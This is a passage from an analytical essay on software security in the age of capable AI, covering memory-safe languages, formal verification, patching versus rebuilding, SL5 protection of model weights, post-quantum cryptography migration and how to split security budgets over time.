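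The thousandfold difference probably overstates Rust's advantage. People have had much longer to search the old code, and densities depend heavily on what one counts. For example, OpenBSD's C code averaged 6.6 reported flaws of all kinds per million lines in Ozment and Schechter's study. The fall from 223 to under 50 is better evidence because it doesn't rely on comparing densities in old and new code. It also fits the stock model, with Rust reducing the number of new flaws while ordinary repair removes the old ones.

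Google's programmers also work faster in Rust. They spend about 25% less time reviewing each change and withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep reasonably compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of developers, but teams may choose Rust for the jobs that suit it.

A memory-safe language such as Rust doesn't stop a program from correctly carrying out a bad instruction. MONAI Label, for instance, is mainly Python, which is also memory-safe, and the Cairn agents still broke into it.

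### Translating old code

Mozilla helped pioneer Rust but says it can't stop all its other work to rewrite decades of C++ code. Automatic translation could reduce the work of rewriting, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme to convert C into Rust.

A simple tool can translate line by line, but much of the result consists of "unsafe" sections, which carry over the old dangers. An AI model then has to work out what the original programmer meant and express it in a form the compiler can check. Developers run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Some differences are old bugs, while others are oddities that customers' programs depend on. A faithful translation also copies any mistake in the program's logic.

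A proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. Ammann describes a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in the language Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That is impressive, but a program that copied files without compressing them would have the same property. A company replacing the old zlib would also want proof that the new one can read files the old one made.

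### What a proof needs

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Somebody then writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a small, separate program checks each step of the proof. The result also depends on assumptions about everything outside the proof, such as the processor.

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Researchers proved that its C code always follows a specification of what the kernel must do in response to each request. This rules out memory errors and many other kinds of bug in that code. The original proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions were correct.

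DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, tried these methods on vehicles, including a small drone and a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Teams rebuilt critical software with verified components and used seL4 to separate the parts. In the helicopter test, the attackers began with control of the camera software and still could not reach the flight controls. This is strong evidence that a verified barrier can contain a break-in, though the attackers were human experts with limited time, which is a weaker test than an attack by today's models.

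The obstacle has been the labor that verification takes. According to Ammann's figures, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take 2,900 person-years, and a modern browser has many millions. Some of the work on seL4 went into tools that later projects could reuse, so the estimate is high, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

### What AI-written proofs change

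Models can now write many proofs, and nobody has to trust the models because the proof checker rejects proofs with mistakes. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications in which ordinary models produced verified code for 82%, 44% or 27% of tasks, depending on the proof language. Those scores are a year old, and models have since become much better at mathematics. However, the tasks began with a finished specification, which real software rarely has.

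Suppose a fifth of seL4's 27 person-years went to deciding what to prove and what to assume, and the rest to the proof. If AI cut the work on the proof by 95%, the total would fall to about 6.5 person-years, with 5.4 of them still spent by people on those decisions. That is about a quarter of the original effort rather than a twentieth, and even if the proof took no effort at all, the total would still be 5.4. The one-fifth share is a guess, but the more AI can do, the more the remaining effort depends on people who understand the system. AI should also help maintain proofs, since a change to the code can break them.

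Ammann runs a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, which offered £20 million in 2026 for work of this kind. Teams work in eight-week rounds, and outside testers attack what the teams deliver in each round. The results should be better evidence about real software than another benchmark would be.

### Gaps around the proof

A specification can omit a step that attackers can exploit. The procedure devices use to agree on a key for encrypted Wi-Fi had a mathematical proof of security. In 2017 the researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens tricked devices into installing a key a second time, which let them decrypt traffic. Their attack was consistent with the proof, which didn't cover when a device installs its key.

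Flaws can also lie in whatever the proof assumes. A correct program can still leak secrets through the timing of the processor it runs on. Attackers could even target the proof checker, and Ammann lists checkers among the software most worth verifying.

Other attacks, apparently including the Binance theft, don't need a software flaw. Even verified software accepts commands from anyone with a valid login. As code improves, Schneier expects attackers to turn to deceiving users and stealing their logins. That shift would still be progress, because such attacks are often harder to repeat on a million machines at once, though AI is making deception easier too.

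Some old equipment can't be patched, and even a perfect replacement doesn't help the owners until they buy it. A verified component at the edge of the network could protect several old machines at once by passing on only well-formed messages. Ammann considers such retrofits one of the promising uses of proof.

### Can patching suffice?

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that repairs don't add up to lasting security. In Galois' view, defenders will keep losing even if flaws are found faster, because they have to find every flaw while attackers need only one good one. Galois develops formal verification and wants more of it, so its case deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's case for AI scanning.

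The stock model supports part of the argument. As long as programmers keep adding flaws, repair alone never brings the number to zero.

But attackers often need more than one flaw. To take over a computer through Firefox, they usually need one in the code that displays pages and another to get out of the sandbox. Willison noted that the browser's existing defences blocked many of the attacks Mozilla's AI system attempted. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in each layer, the chance of getting through both is 4%. If repairs halve the chance for each layer, the combined chance drops to 1%. Incomplete repair of layered software therefore helps much more than the slogan about needing only one flaw suggests.

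Galois goes too far in calling proof "the last patch you need", given the gaps around proofs. The case for rebuilding is strongest where many people depend on a component, its job is easy to state and its code changes slowly, as with encryption libraries or the barriers between programs. Patching may well be enough for a small, stable program that sits behind other defences. A large product that changes every week needs safer ways of writing new code, whether its old code is patched or rebuilt.

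### The objection from cost and incentives

Memory-safe languages and formal verification have existed for decades, yet much software is still built without them. Economists attribute this to incentives, because the people who could make software safe often don't bear the losses when it isn't. Buyers can't easily see how secure a product is, so they choose on price and features, and the company that ships first wins the customers.

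Suppose a rebuild costs a software maker $5 million and would spare its customers $10 million in losses. If the maker bears only a tenth of those losses, the rebuild saves it just $1 million, so the maker won't go ahead. Making it liable for 60% of the losses would make the rebuild worthwhile, and so would AI that cut the cost to $800,000. On this view insecurity is mainly an economic problem, but technology still matters because the cheaper a rebuild is, the less liability is needed to make it worthwhile.

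Google's experience with Rust suggests that incentives can change without new rules, since the safer language also saved its programmers time. But Google is unusual because it employs experts and its reputation is at stake when Android fails. A small supplier of factory controllers has neither reason to switch. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is aimed at such companies and requires manufacturers to deal with flaws during a product's support period.

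Money can also change a project that has no customers to answer to. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed passwords and keys on a large share of the world's websites. Companies that had been using the library for free then began to fund it. By the end of 2016 its developers were making three times as many changes a month, had fixed 91 flaws and had made the code considerably simpler, all without needing to invent anything.

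### Software that repairs itself

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) imagine a different route, in which repair becomes so fast that rebuilding matters less. AI first helps individual researchers, and companies then make the research routine. Next, software makers build discovery and repair into development and fix most flaws before release. Finally, customers use their own agents to find and patch flaws in the programs they run, without waiting for the supplier. The authors call this last stage the self-healing network, and say they are speculating.

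The idea is attractive because, in the stock model, very fast repair could make up for adding new code very quickly. With 400 new flaws a year, removing 30% of the stock annually left 1,333 flaws. Removing half of the stock every month would leave about 67, the same as in the program with very little new code.

AI patching would also have to be reliable. In a later essay, Schneier listed unknowns including whether AI can write dependable patches, how many subtle flaws there are, and whether attackers can manipulate the defending agents. He was less confident about patching than about finding flaws, because writing a patch requires understanding the whole system. It is also unclear whether the hospital or the supplier is responsible if a hospital's agent changes its records program and the program then loses data. Most software licences don't allow for such changes.

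In Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, those built on the same model tended to make the same choices. A bad repair could therefore also appear on thousands of networks at once, much as CrowdStrike's update did. Staged releases would help, and so would combining repair with rebuilding. An agent could install a change without human approval if it came with a machine-checked proof that the important properties still held. Until something like that exists, self-repair is most plausible inside one company's own software, where somebody can test the result and undo it.

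### Repairs that also build towards the hardened state

For example, a website that lets people upload pictures might have image-reading code that keeps turning out to have flaws. A firewall rule that blocks one malicious file helps until the flaw is patched, but has little value afterward. The patch removes that one flaw permanently. A test added with the patch can feed similar files to all of the site's image readers, which can catch the same mistake in other places and in future versions. Replacing the image reader with one written in a memory-safe language removes most memory-safety flaws, and Google's Chromium browser project has already done this for PNG images and web fonts. If hardly anyone uses an image format, removing support for it is even better.

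Some protections work even against flaws that nobody has found. Google's one near-miss in Rust would have been harmless on most Android phones, because the system that allocates memory puts guard areas around large blocks, and a program that accesses one crashes. Removing unneeded permissions also protects against undiscovered flaws. Automatic updating does not fix flaws itself, but it lowers C_pub for every later flaw, and Rescorla was already recommending it in 2004.

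If a company plans to switch off a server in March, patching it brings no benefit after that. The patch may still be the most urgent job of the week if attackers are using the flaw. But a team that spends all year on such jobs will still rely on the same software next year, such as an image reader, and will have more flaws to fix in it.

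## Work that has to start early because it takes years

Urgent repairs can easily crowd out work whose benefit is years away, such as a secure data centre due to open in 2032, because nothing visibly goes wrong on the day it becomes too late to start.

### The latest safe start

The latest safe start for a piece of work is the date people need its protection minus its lead time. A company that needs a secure building in January 2032 can start as late as January 2029 if construction takes three years. If construction takes five years, it must start by January 2027, which makes the building more urgent than any repair that can wait until February 2027.

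Neither date is certain in practice. Imagine that the company might need the building in January 2030, 2032 or 2034, and that construction might take two, three or four years, with all nine combinations equally likely. The averages are 2032 and three years, so January 2029 still looks like the right time to start. The chance of finishing in time is less comforting:

| Start in January of | Chance of finishing in time |
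|---|---|
| 2027 | 89% |
| 2028 | 78% |
| 2029 | 56% |
| 2030 | 44% |

If being a year late does the company no more harm than starting a year too early, 2029 is still the best choice. If each year of lateness does five times as much harm, starting in January 2027 does the least harm on average. Uncertainty moves the start earlier when being late is worse than being early. In security it is often much worse, because the theft of an AI model can't be undone, while opening a building a year early only ties up money.

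Waiting also has some value, since tools get cheaper and the company learns more about what it needs. The company can keep much of that value by starting with the cheap stages, such as a survey of sites, which commits it to very little. It can still change its plans before it pours any concrete.

### Five levels of protection for AI models

Keeping a frontier model safe from foreign intelligence services is the clearest case of work with a long lead time. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how to protect a model's weights, the parameters that a thief would copy. It cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief therefore skips nearly all the expense. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, the RAND team defined five security levels. Ladish (2024), in *AI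 companies are not on track to secure model weights*, explained them in roughly these terms:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals trying their luck |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing emails |
| 3 | Skilled and fairly well-funded groups that don't work for a state |
| 4 | Most state operations with moderate resources |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is one of their top priorities |

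Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. Thiergart guessed in *Security* (May 2025) that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Companies don't publish their level, so these are informed impressions. If both are about right, companies moved up by less than one level in 15 months, and the top levels are the hardest to reach.

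### What the SL5 standard puts first

Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion, years to spend and expertise well ahead of anything public. The draft covers only the controls that organisations must plan years ahead, so it leaves out most of those a secure site would need. The controls it covers fall mainly into three groups.

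The first task is constructing secure buildings. Staff and machines with access to a protected model have to be inside rooms built much like those in which US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. Shielding keeps in the faint radio signals that computers give off, and special power equipment prevents anyone from working out what the machines are doing from their electricity use. Builders can't easily add these protections to a finished hall full of running computers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that for data centres generally, building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way.

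The second group is AI chips. The draft requires a chip to block access to its memory, even from the computer it is plugged into, to encrypt what it sends to other chips, and to resist physical tampering. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to withstand physical attack. Chip designers have to add such features before a design goes to the factory, so a customer who asks for them after the chips go on sale has to wait for a later generation.

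Finding and vetting staff is the third task that has to start early. Nobody may enter the protected rooms alone, and at least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Vetting them involves a long disclosure form and interviews with them and their references. A company also needs specialists to run the vetting, and they are scarce.

Some measures are quick to install but affect what the company has to build. The draft calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area where the weights are kept. At one megabit per second, a limit invented here for illustration, copying out a five-terabyte model would take about 15 months, even if nobody noticed the theft. Nearly 11 gigabytes a day could still leave, which is plenty for written answers. But a training run spread over several sites exchanges far more data, and the draft proposes that staff carry the excess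 between sites on encrypted disks. A company that finds this unworkable needs one site big enough for the whole run, and it must know this before it chooses the land.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, because they expect AI to be doing much of AI research by then. A stolen model could then speed up the thief's own research. They want companies to finish the slow parts in advance, so that a company could switch on the full protection within six months of deciding to. They don't ask companies to work under SL5 rules today.

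Brundage's *Why Security Comes First* gives a further reason to begin with the physical work. Secure chips, data centres and clearances take longer than the gap between model generations, and AI can speed up software work more easily than physical work. Nobody has reported AI speeding up the construction of shielded buildings as it has the writing of exploits. As AI shortens other tasks, physical construction takes up a larger share of the remaining delay.

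### The dates for one facility

The draft gives no construction times, so the durations below are assumptions. The first three kinds of work can happen at the same time, but all three must finish before installation begins.

| Work | Assumed time | Latest start for protection by January 2029 | Latest start for protection by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, design and construction | 24 months | July 2026 | July 2027 |
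| Chips with the new security features | 36 months | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| Recruiting and vetting staff | 12 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Installation and testing | 6 months | July 2028 | July 2029 |

In December 2026, a company starting from nothing is already too late to start either the building or the chips in time for the 2029 date. To meet the 2030 date, it could wait another seven months to start the building, but it needed to start on the chips five months earlier. If it starts everything in January 2027, the chips arrive in January 2030 and the facility is ready that July. Hiring more builders wouldn't make the facility ready sooner, because the chips would still delay it. The company could be ready in July 2029 if it accepted existing chips, which have weaker protection against tampering.

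Chipmakers may already be working on some of these features, which would shorten the 36 months. Even so, a company should ask them now, because asking takes almost no effort and the chips take the longest.

### Reasons to hold back

Full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Ladish's rough guess was a third of an AI company's whole budget. Thiergart also warned that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have a "prohibitive" effect on productivity, and that leading engineers won't move to the desert to be near a data centre.

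Nevo answers that preparing the option doesn't slow anyone down, because the awkward rules apply only after a company switches them on. Whether the preparation is worth paying for depends on how likely the company is to need it. Suppose shielding costs $200 million during construction and $600 million afterwards. Building it in is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing it exceeds one in three. If fitting it later would also close the site for a year, at a cost of $1 billion, the threshold drops to one in eight. A company can therefore reasonably pay for something it will probably never use.

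That answer doesn't cover what happens after the switch. A company that followed SL5 rules while its rivals didn't would fall behind, and other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. Nevo and Brundage conclude that companies won't do enough on their own. So a company may have good reason to build the option and still be unwilling to use it without government pressure or an agreement with its rivals.

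Designs can also go out of date before they are built. Chips and cooling systems change every few years, but walls, guards and the distance to the fence change much less, so it makes sense to settle those first and leave room for different machines. Nevo suggests small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. Their operators would find design mistakes cheaply, and the facilities could house a model in an emergency if it turns out to be dangerous after training.

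A model may also lose its value to thieves. If open-weight models match a closed model's cyber skills within four to seven months, a secure building protects the closed model's lead for only about half a year. This is a good argument against SL5 for ordinary commercial models, but a weaker one for a model that does AI research, because half a year's lead might then matter a great deal. Thiergart added that rivals who have caught up would still have reason to sabotage each other's models, and SL5 should also prevent sabotage.

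A more serious doubt is whether anyone can meet the requirements at all. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand the best state attackers. They also note that nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an expert attacker has poisoned. IAPS points out that foreign hackers frequently break into high-security government systems. The weights also aren't the only secret to protect. A useful research idea may fit in a few lines of code or in an engineer's head, so limiting how fast data can leave doesn't protect it. A later RAND report found such insights "far harder to contain" than weights.

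Partial success would still help by making theft slower and more expensive. But a spy on the staff can defeat even very good defenses against outsiders, so spending tens of billions on those defenses would be unwise until someone has a credible way to vet staff. Research on the open questions, early talks with chipmakers and a pilot site are easier to justify today, and they have to come first anyway.

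Cheaper protection is available now. RAND noted that most people who use a model don't need to read its full weights, so a company can give them an interface that doesn't allow copying. The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for the computers that AI runs on, described in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends rehearsed plans for a theft of weights and safer ways to update the software inside devices. Companies should take these steps before considering shielded walls, because criminals are a threat today. But these steps won't stop a determined major power, and completing them doesn't shorten the time it takes to construct a secure building.

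### When encryption has to change

Almost everything on the internet relies on public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The main kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that experts expect quantum computers can't solve in a reasonable time either.

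No quantum computer can do this yet, but an eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and wait. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing so, in a press release quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The deadline for switching therefore comes well before the day somebody breaks the code. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality with three numbers:

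- x, the number of years the data must stay secret
- y, the number of years it takes to switch to new encryption
- z, the number of years until someone can break the old encryption

An organisation that starts switching today still sends some messages under the old encryption until year y. A message sent on the last day has to stay secret until year y + x, and from year z the eavesdropper can read it. So the organisation is already too late for some of its data if:

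x + y > z

The latest safe start is z − x − y years from now. The table assumes a switch that takes five years.

| Data | Years it must stay secret | Latest safe start if the code breaks in 15 years | Latest safe start if it breaks in 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 1 | In 9 years | Now |
| Product plans | 5 | In 5 years | 4 years ago |
| Patient records | 25 | 15 years ago | 24 years ago |

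A hospital that finds it should have started 15 years ago still has reason to hurry, because every year it cuts from the switch protects another year's worth of patient records. It cannot protect the records that eavesdroppers have already copied.

Digital signatures prove that a message or a software update is genuine. They keep nothing secret, so x is zero, and a forger gains nothing until the code can be broken. But a factory controller may run for 20 years and check its updates with a method that nobody can change. Replacing the last of these controllers then takes 20 years, so y alone may exceed z. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives long-lived equipment like this as one reason for the NSA's urgency.

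Of the three numbers, z is the least certain. Its true value may also stay hidden, because an intelligence service that learned to break the code would have a strong reason not to reveal it.

### What the AI companies published and what they withheld

At the end of 2026 two sets of discoveries became public within days of each other, and many people confused them.

On 30 November Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found a quantum attack on some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that have extra structure. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on hard problems of this type. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the standards than earlier attacks, which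 were already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few.

The result matters because the attack improves relative to older attacks as each structured component of the lattice gets bigger. The two standards, however, keep that size fixed and add more components to increase strength. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack, but it still advised organisations to continue switching because a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far less effort.

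The other discoveries remain secret. On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call to move faster. The next day NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

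Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's confidence seems to refer to the published lattice work. NIST told the public nothing about the secret discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's new standards. The companies didn't reveal their methods, name the encryption, or say how practical an attack would be.

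Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. The NSA advised operators to look for certain methods it doesn't approve, including the most common elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that curves with 256-bit keys are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for larger curves, so it might have listed the same methods without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the NSA usually recommends one method from each family, so not recommending a method doesn't prove it is weak. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do.

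Valsorda may well be right, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell. The two companies' plans are more informative than the wording of the NSA's list. The companies had expected to finish switching their own systems in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Because such a change is expensive and the companies know what the weaknesses are, it suggests that they have cut their estimate of z, or at least no longer trust the old one. If the attack works on ordinary computers, z no longer depends on progress in quantum computing.

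*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. Two days later the AI companies confirmed that the weaknesses were real, but they too denied any immediate threat to the public. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the switch a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Soghoian worried that panic would lead to something like the Year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing, with hasty changes taking important systems down.

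Most organisations can act without knowing which reading is correct. They can list where they use encryption, which breaks nothing and takes longer than people expect. Then they can change how their systems agree on keys, starting with the data that must stay secret longest, because eavesdroppers may be copying it now. Signatures can follow, but Valsorda no longer thinks they can wait for years. An AI company that controls most of its own software may finish in months, but a bank with thousands of cash machines will probably take longer, so it has more reason to start the list this week.

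### The risk of moving to something that fails

An organisation that switches early may pick a replacement that somebody later breaks. HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature method, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

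If breaking a key was supposed to take 2^128 steps, halving the key's strength cuts that to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users, but a company that had built it into its products in 2025 would have had to replace it everywhere.

HAWK is a good reason to avoid candidates still under review. It is a weaker reason to avoid ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which have finished review and which Anthropic's new attack doesn't threaten in practice. But two years of review by human experts is now weaker evidence of security than it was, and the finished standards depend on structured lattices, which are now being studied closely with AI models.

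One of the two precautions CIRG recommended is a hybrid, which combines cryptographic methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. This matters most for secrets, because if a method fails in 2032, nobody can re-encrypt the messages that eavesdroppers copied in 2027. However, pairing a new method with RSA helps only until someone can break RSA.

The other precaution is to design systems so that one method can replace another quickly. Suppose a switch costs $10 million and the new method has a 10% chance of failing within ten years. If the method is built deep into every product, replacing it costs $10 million, so the risk adds $1 million to the expected cost of the switch. If an ordinary update can replace it for $1 million, the risk adds only $100,000. For many organisations, that is a small price for protecting two years of records that waiting would leave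 exposed.

Designing systems so that their encryption can be replaced quickly also shortens the lead time for every later switch. A hospital buying a scanner in 2027 that will run for 15 years should ask whether the manufacturer can change the scanner's encryption with an update. If not, the hospital can choose the encryption only before it signs the contract.

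## Dividing money and effort between now and later

A hospital may have hundreds of patches to install, a records system that needs rewriting and a five-year switch to new encryption, all paid for from one budget. The manager has to decide how much to spend on each job, not just rank them by importance, because the first few weeks of work on a job usually achieve more than the last few.

### A procedure for the split

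1. List the options, including cheap ones such as closing unused accounts.
2. Estimate how much harm each option would prevent if severe attacks came soon, and how much if they came late.
3. Allow for lead time by counting an option's protection only from the date it is in place.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of that scenario, and add the results for each option.
5. Give the next unit of money to the option where it prevents the most harm, and repeat until the money runs out.

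The last unit of money or effort spent on each option should prevent about the same amount of harm. If it doesn't, moving a unit from the option where it prevents less harm to the one where it prevents more would do more good. A job that can't safely start later than this year belongs on this year's list, even if its benefit is far off.

### A budget of 100 units

Suppose a company can spend 100 units on repairing its current systems, rebuilding them, or building infrastructure that takes years to complete. Severe attacks will begin either within a year or only after five years. The invented scores below show how useful each option is over the next ten years.

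| Option | Severe attacks within a year | Severe attacks only after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 10 | 2 |
| Rebuilding | 4 | 8 |
| Long-lead infrastructure | 2 | 6 |

Repair scores low in the late scenario because by then programmers will have replaced much of the repaired software or added new flaws to it. The two slower options still score above zero in the early scenario because attacks that begin next year will probably continue, and the new systems will help once they are ready.

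To model diminishing returns, assume that each option has already had 10 units of work, and that the next unit prevents harm equal to the option's score divided by all the units spent on it so far. At a 50% chance of early attacks, the average scores are 6 for repair, 6 for rebuilding and 4 for infrastructure. The first new unit prevents 0.6 of harm if spent on repair or rebuilding, and 0.4 if spent on infrastructure. The company alternates between repair and rebuilding until each has received 5 new units. The next unit of either would then also prevent only 0.4, so the company starts working on infrastructure too. When the budget runs out, one more unit of work on any option would prevent about 0.12.

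| Chance of severe attacks within a year | Repair | Rebuilding | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 49 | 32 |
| 50% | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| 80% | 58 | 29 | 13 |

Even a manager who is 80% sure of early attacks should spend 42 units on slower work. The probability doesn't have to be very accurate. A company that divides its spending as if the probability were 50%, when the right figure is 20% or 80%, prevents only 3 or 4% less harm than it could have. Spending everything on repair prevents 19% less harm if the right figure is 80%, and 64% less if it is 20%.

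### What changes the split most

The probability matters most in this example, since changing it raises the allocation for repair from 19 units to 58. The next table shows how many units repair should get when one other assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 39 | 58 |
| Early attacks soon stop, so slower work is useless if they come | 22 | 50 | 88 |
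| Repairs last, scoring 6 instead of 2 in the late scenario | 36 | 48 | 61 |
| Infrastructure is delayed, scoring 2 instead of 6 in the late scenario | 27 | 46 | 62 |
| Returns diminish more slowly (50 units of past work on each option, not 10) | 6 | 44 | 77 |

Putting nearly everything into repair when a disaster looks likely makes sense for someone who expects a single brief one, but not for someone who expects attacks to begin soon and continue. Steady losses have been the more common pattern since the 1990s, so they seem the better default assumption. How long repairs last matters more when early attacks are unlikely, and a company can get some idea of this from the age of the flaws it keeps finding.

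Some projects provide no benefit until they receive a minimum amount of money. A half-built shielded building, for example, protects nothing. If infrastructure needed at least 30 units to do any good, spending that much would still be worthwhile at a 50% chance of early attacks, but at 80% the arguments for and against funding it at all would be almost equally strong.

A charity also has to account for what others are funding. If they have already put 40 more units into repair, the charity's own best contribution to repair at 50% drops from 39 units to 14. A larger patching budget may also achieve little this quarter if a company's staff are already fully occupied.

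### Timing and the total amount of work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to favour early scenarios beyond their probability. Many people will have time to work on a threat that arrives late, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives soon. If returns diminish, a unit of work goes further on the early threat, where the total will be smaller. The comparison is:

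value of work on the early threat ÷ value of work on the late one = (p_early ÷ p_late) × (n_early ÷ n_late) × (r_late ÷ r_early)

Here p is the probability of facing the threat, n is how well today's work will fit the problem, and r is the total work people will have done before the threat arrives. Cotton-Barratt applied this to the safety of advanced AI and asked a few colleagues for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable as work on the late one, although the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely. A second model, which assumed that work done now attracts more work later, gave 0.66, slightly favouring the late scenario. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and took neither result literally.

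Those figures are guesses about a different problem, but the reasoning about totals applies to a security budget. The company in the example will have new budgets in 2028 and 2029, which it can spend on rebuilding but not on preventing an attack in 2027. That is a reason to do somewhat more repair now than the table shows. This reason doesn't apply to work that has to start this year to be ready in time.

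Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, had similarly asked in 2014 whether an hour of work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse, is worth more now or later. One reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so they may spend years on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. But a change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, as do training, better organisation and anything else that increases the work available later. Some projects also need an early start because their stages must happen in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper, though Ord was least certain how much this matters. He thought that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of its later value, while early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much.

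A security team's inventory of systems is much less likely to be wasted than a detailed plan to rewrite one program. Every later plan needs the inventory, but the company may drop the program in 2028.

Ord later argued against planning around a single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Under this forecast, a project that needs five years to produce results has about a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its value. It may still be the best choice if it was much better than the alternatives before that reduction.

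A reply in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should still concentrate on early scenarios, partly because that work also tends to be useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at distant scenarios is less useful if AI arrives early. This is plausible for automated tests, but less so for patches to software that will soon be replaced. In the example, whether repairs last makes a difference of 17 units when the chance of early attacks is 20%.

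### How much protection is worth buying

The procedure divides a budget but doesn't say how large it should be. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the standard answer. They considered a firm protecting one set of information. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and v the chance that an attack succeeds without further protection. If the firm spends z, that chance falls to S(z, v). The firm should choose z to maximise:

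[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

An organization should stop adding to its security spending when one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. In one published example, the potential loss is $400,000 and an attack on the unprotected information is certain to succeed. Spending z dollars on security lowers the chance of a breach to 1 ÷ (1 + z/$100,000). The best amount to spend is then $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach and so reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Another $100,000 would cut the chance only from a half to a third, reducing the expected loss by about $67,000.

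Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach. For both, they proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They also found that the most vulnerable information doesn't always deserve the most money, because it may cost too much to protect. A firm may do better to focus its spending on moderately vulnerable information.

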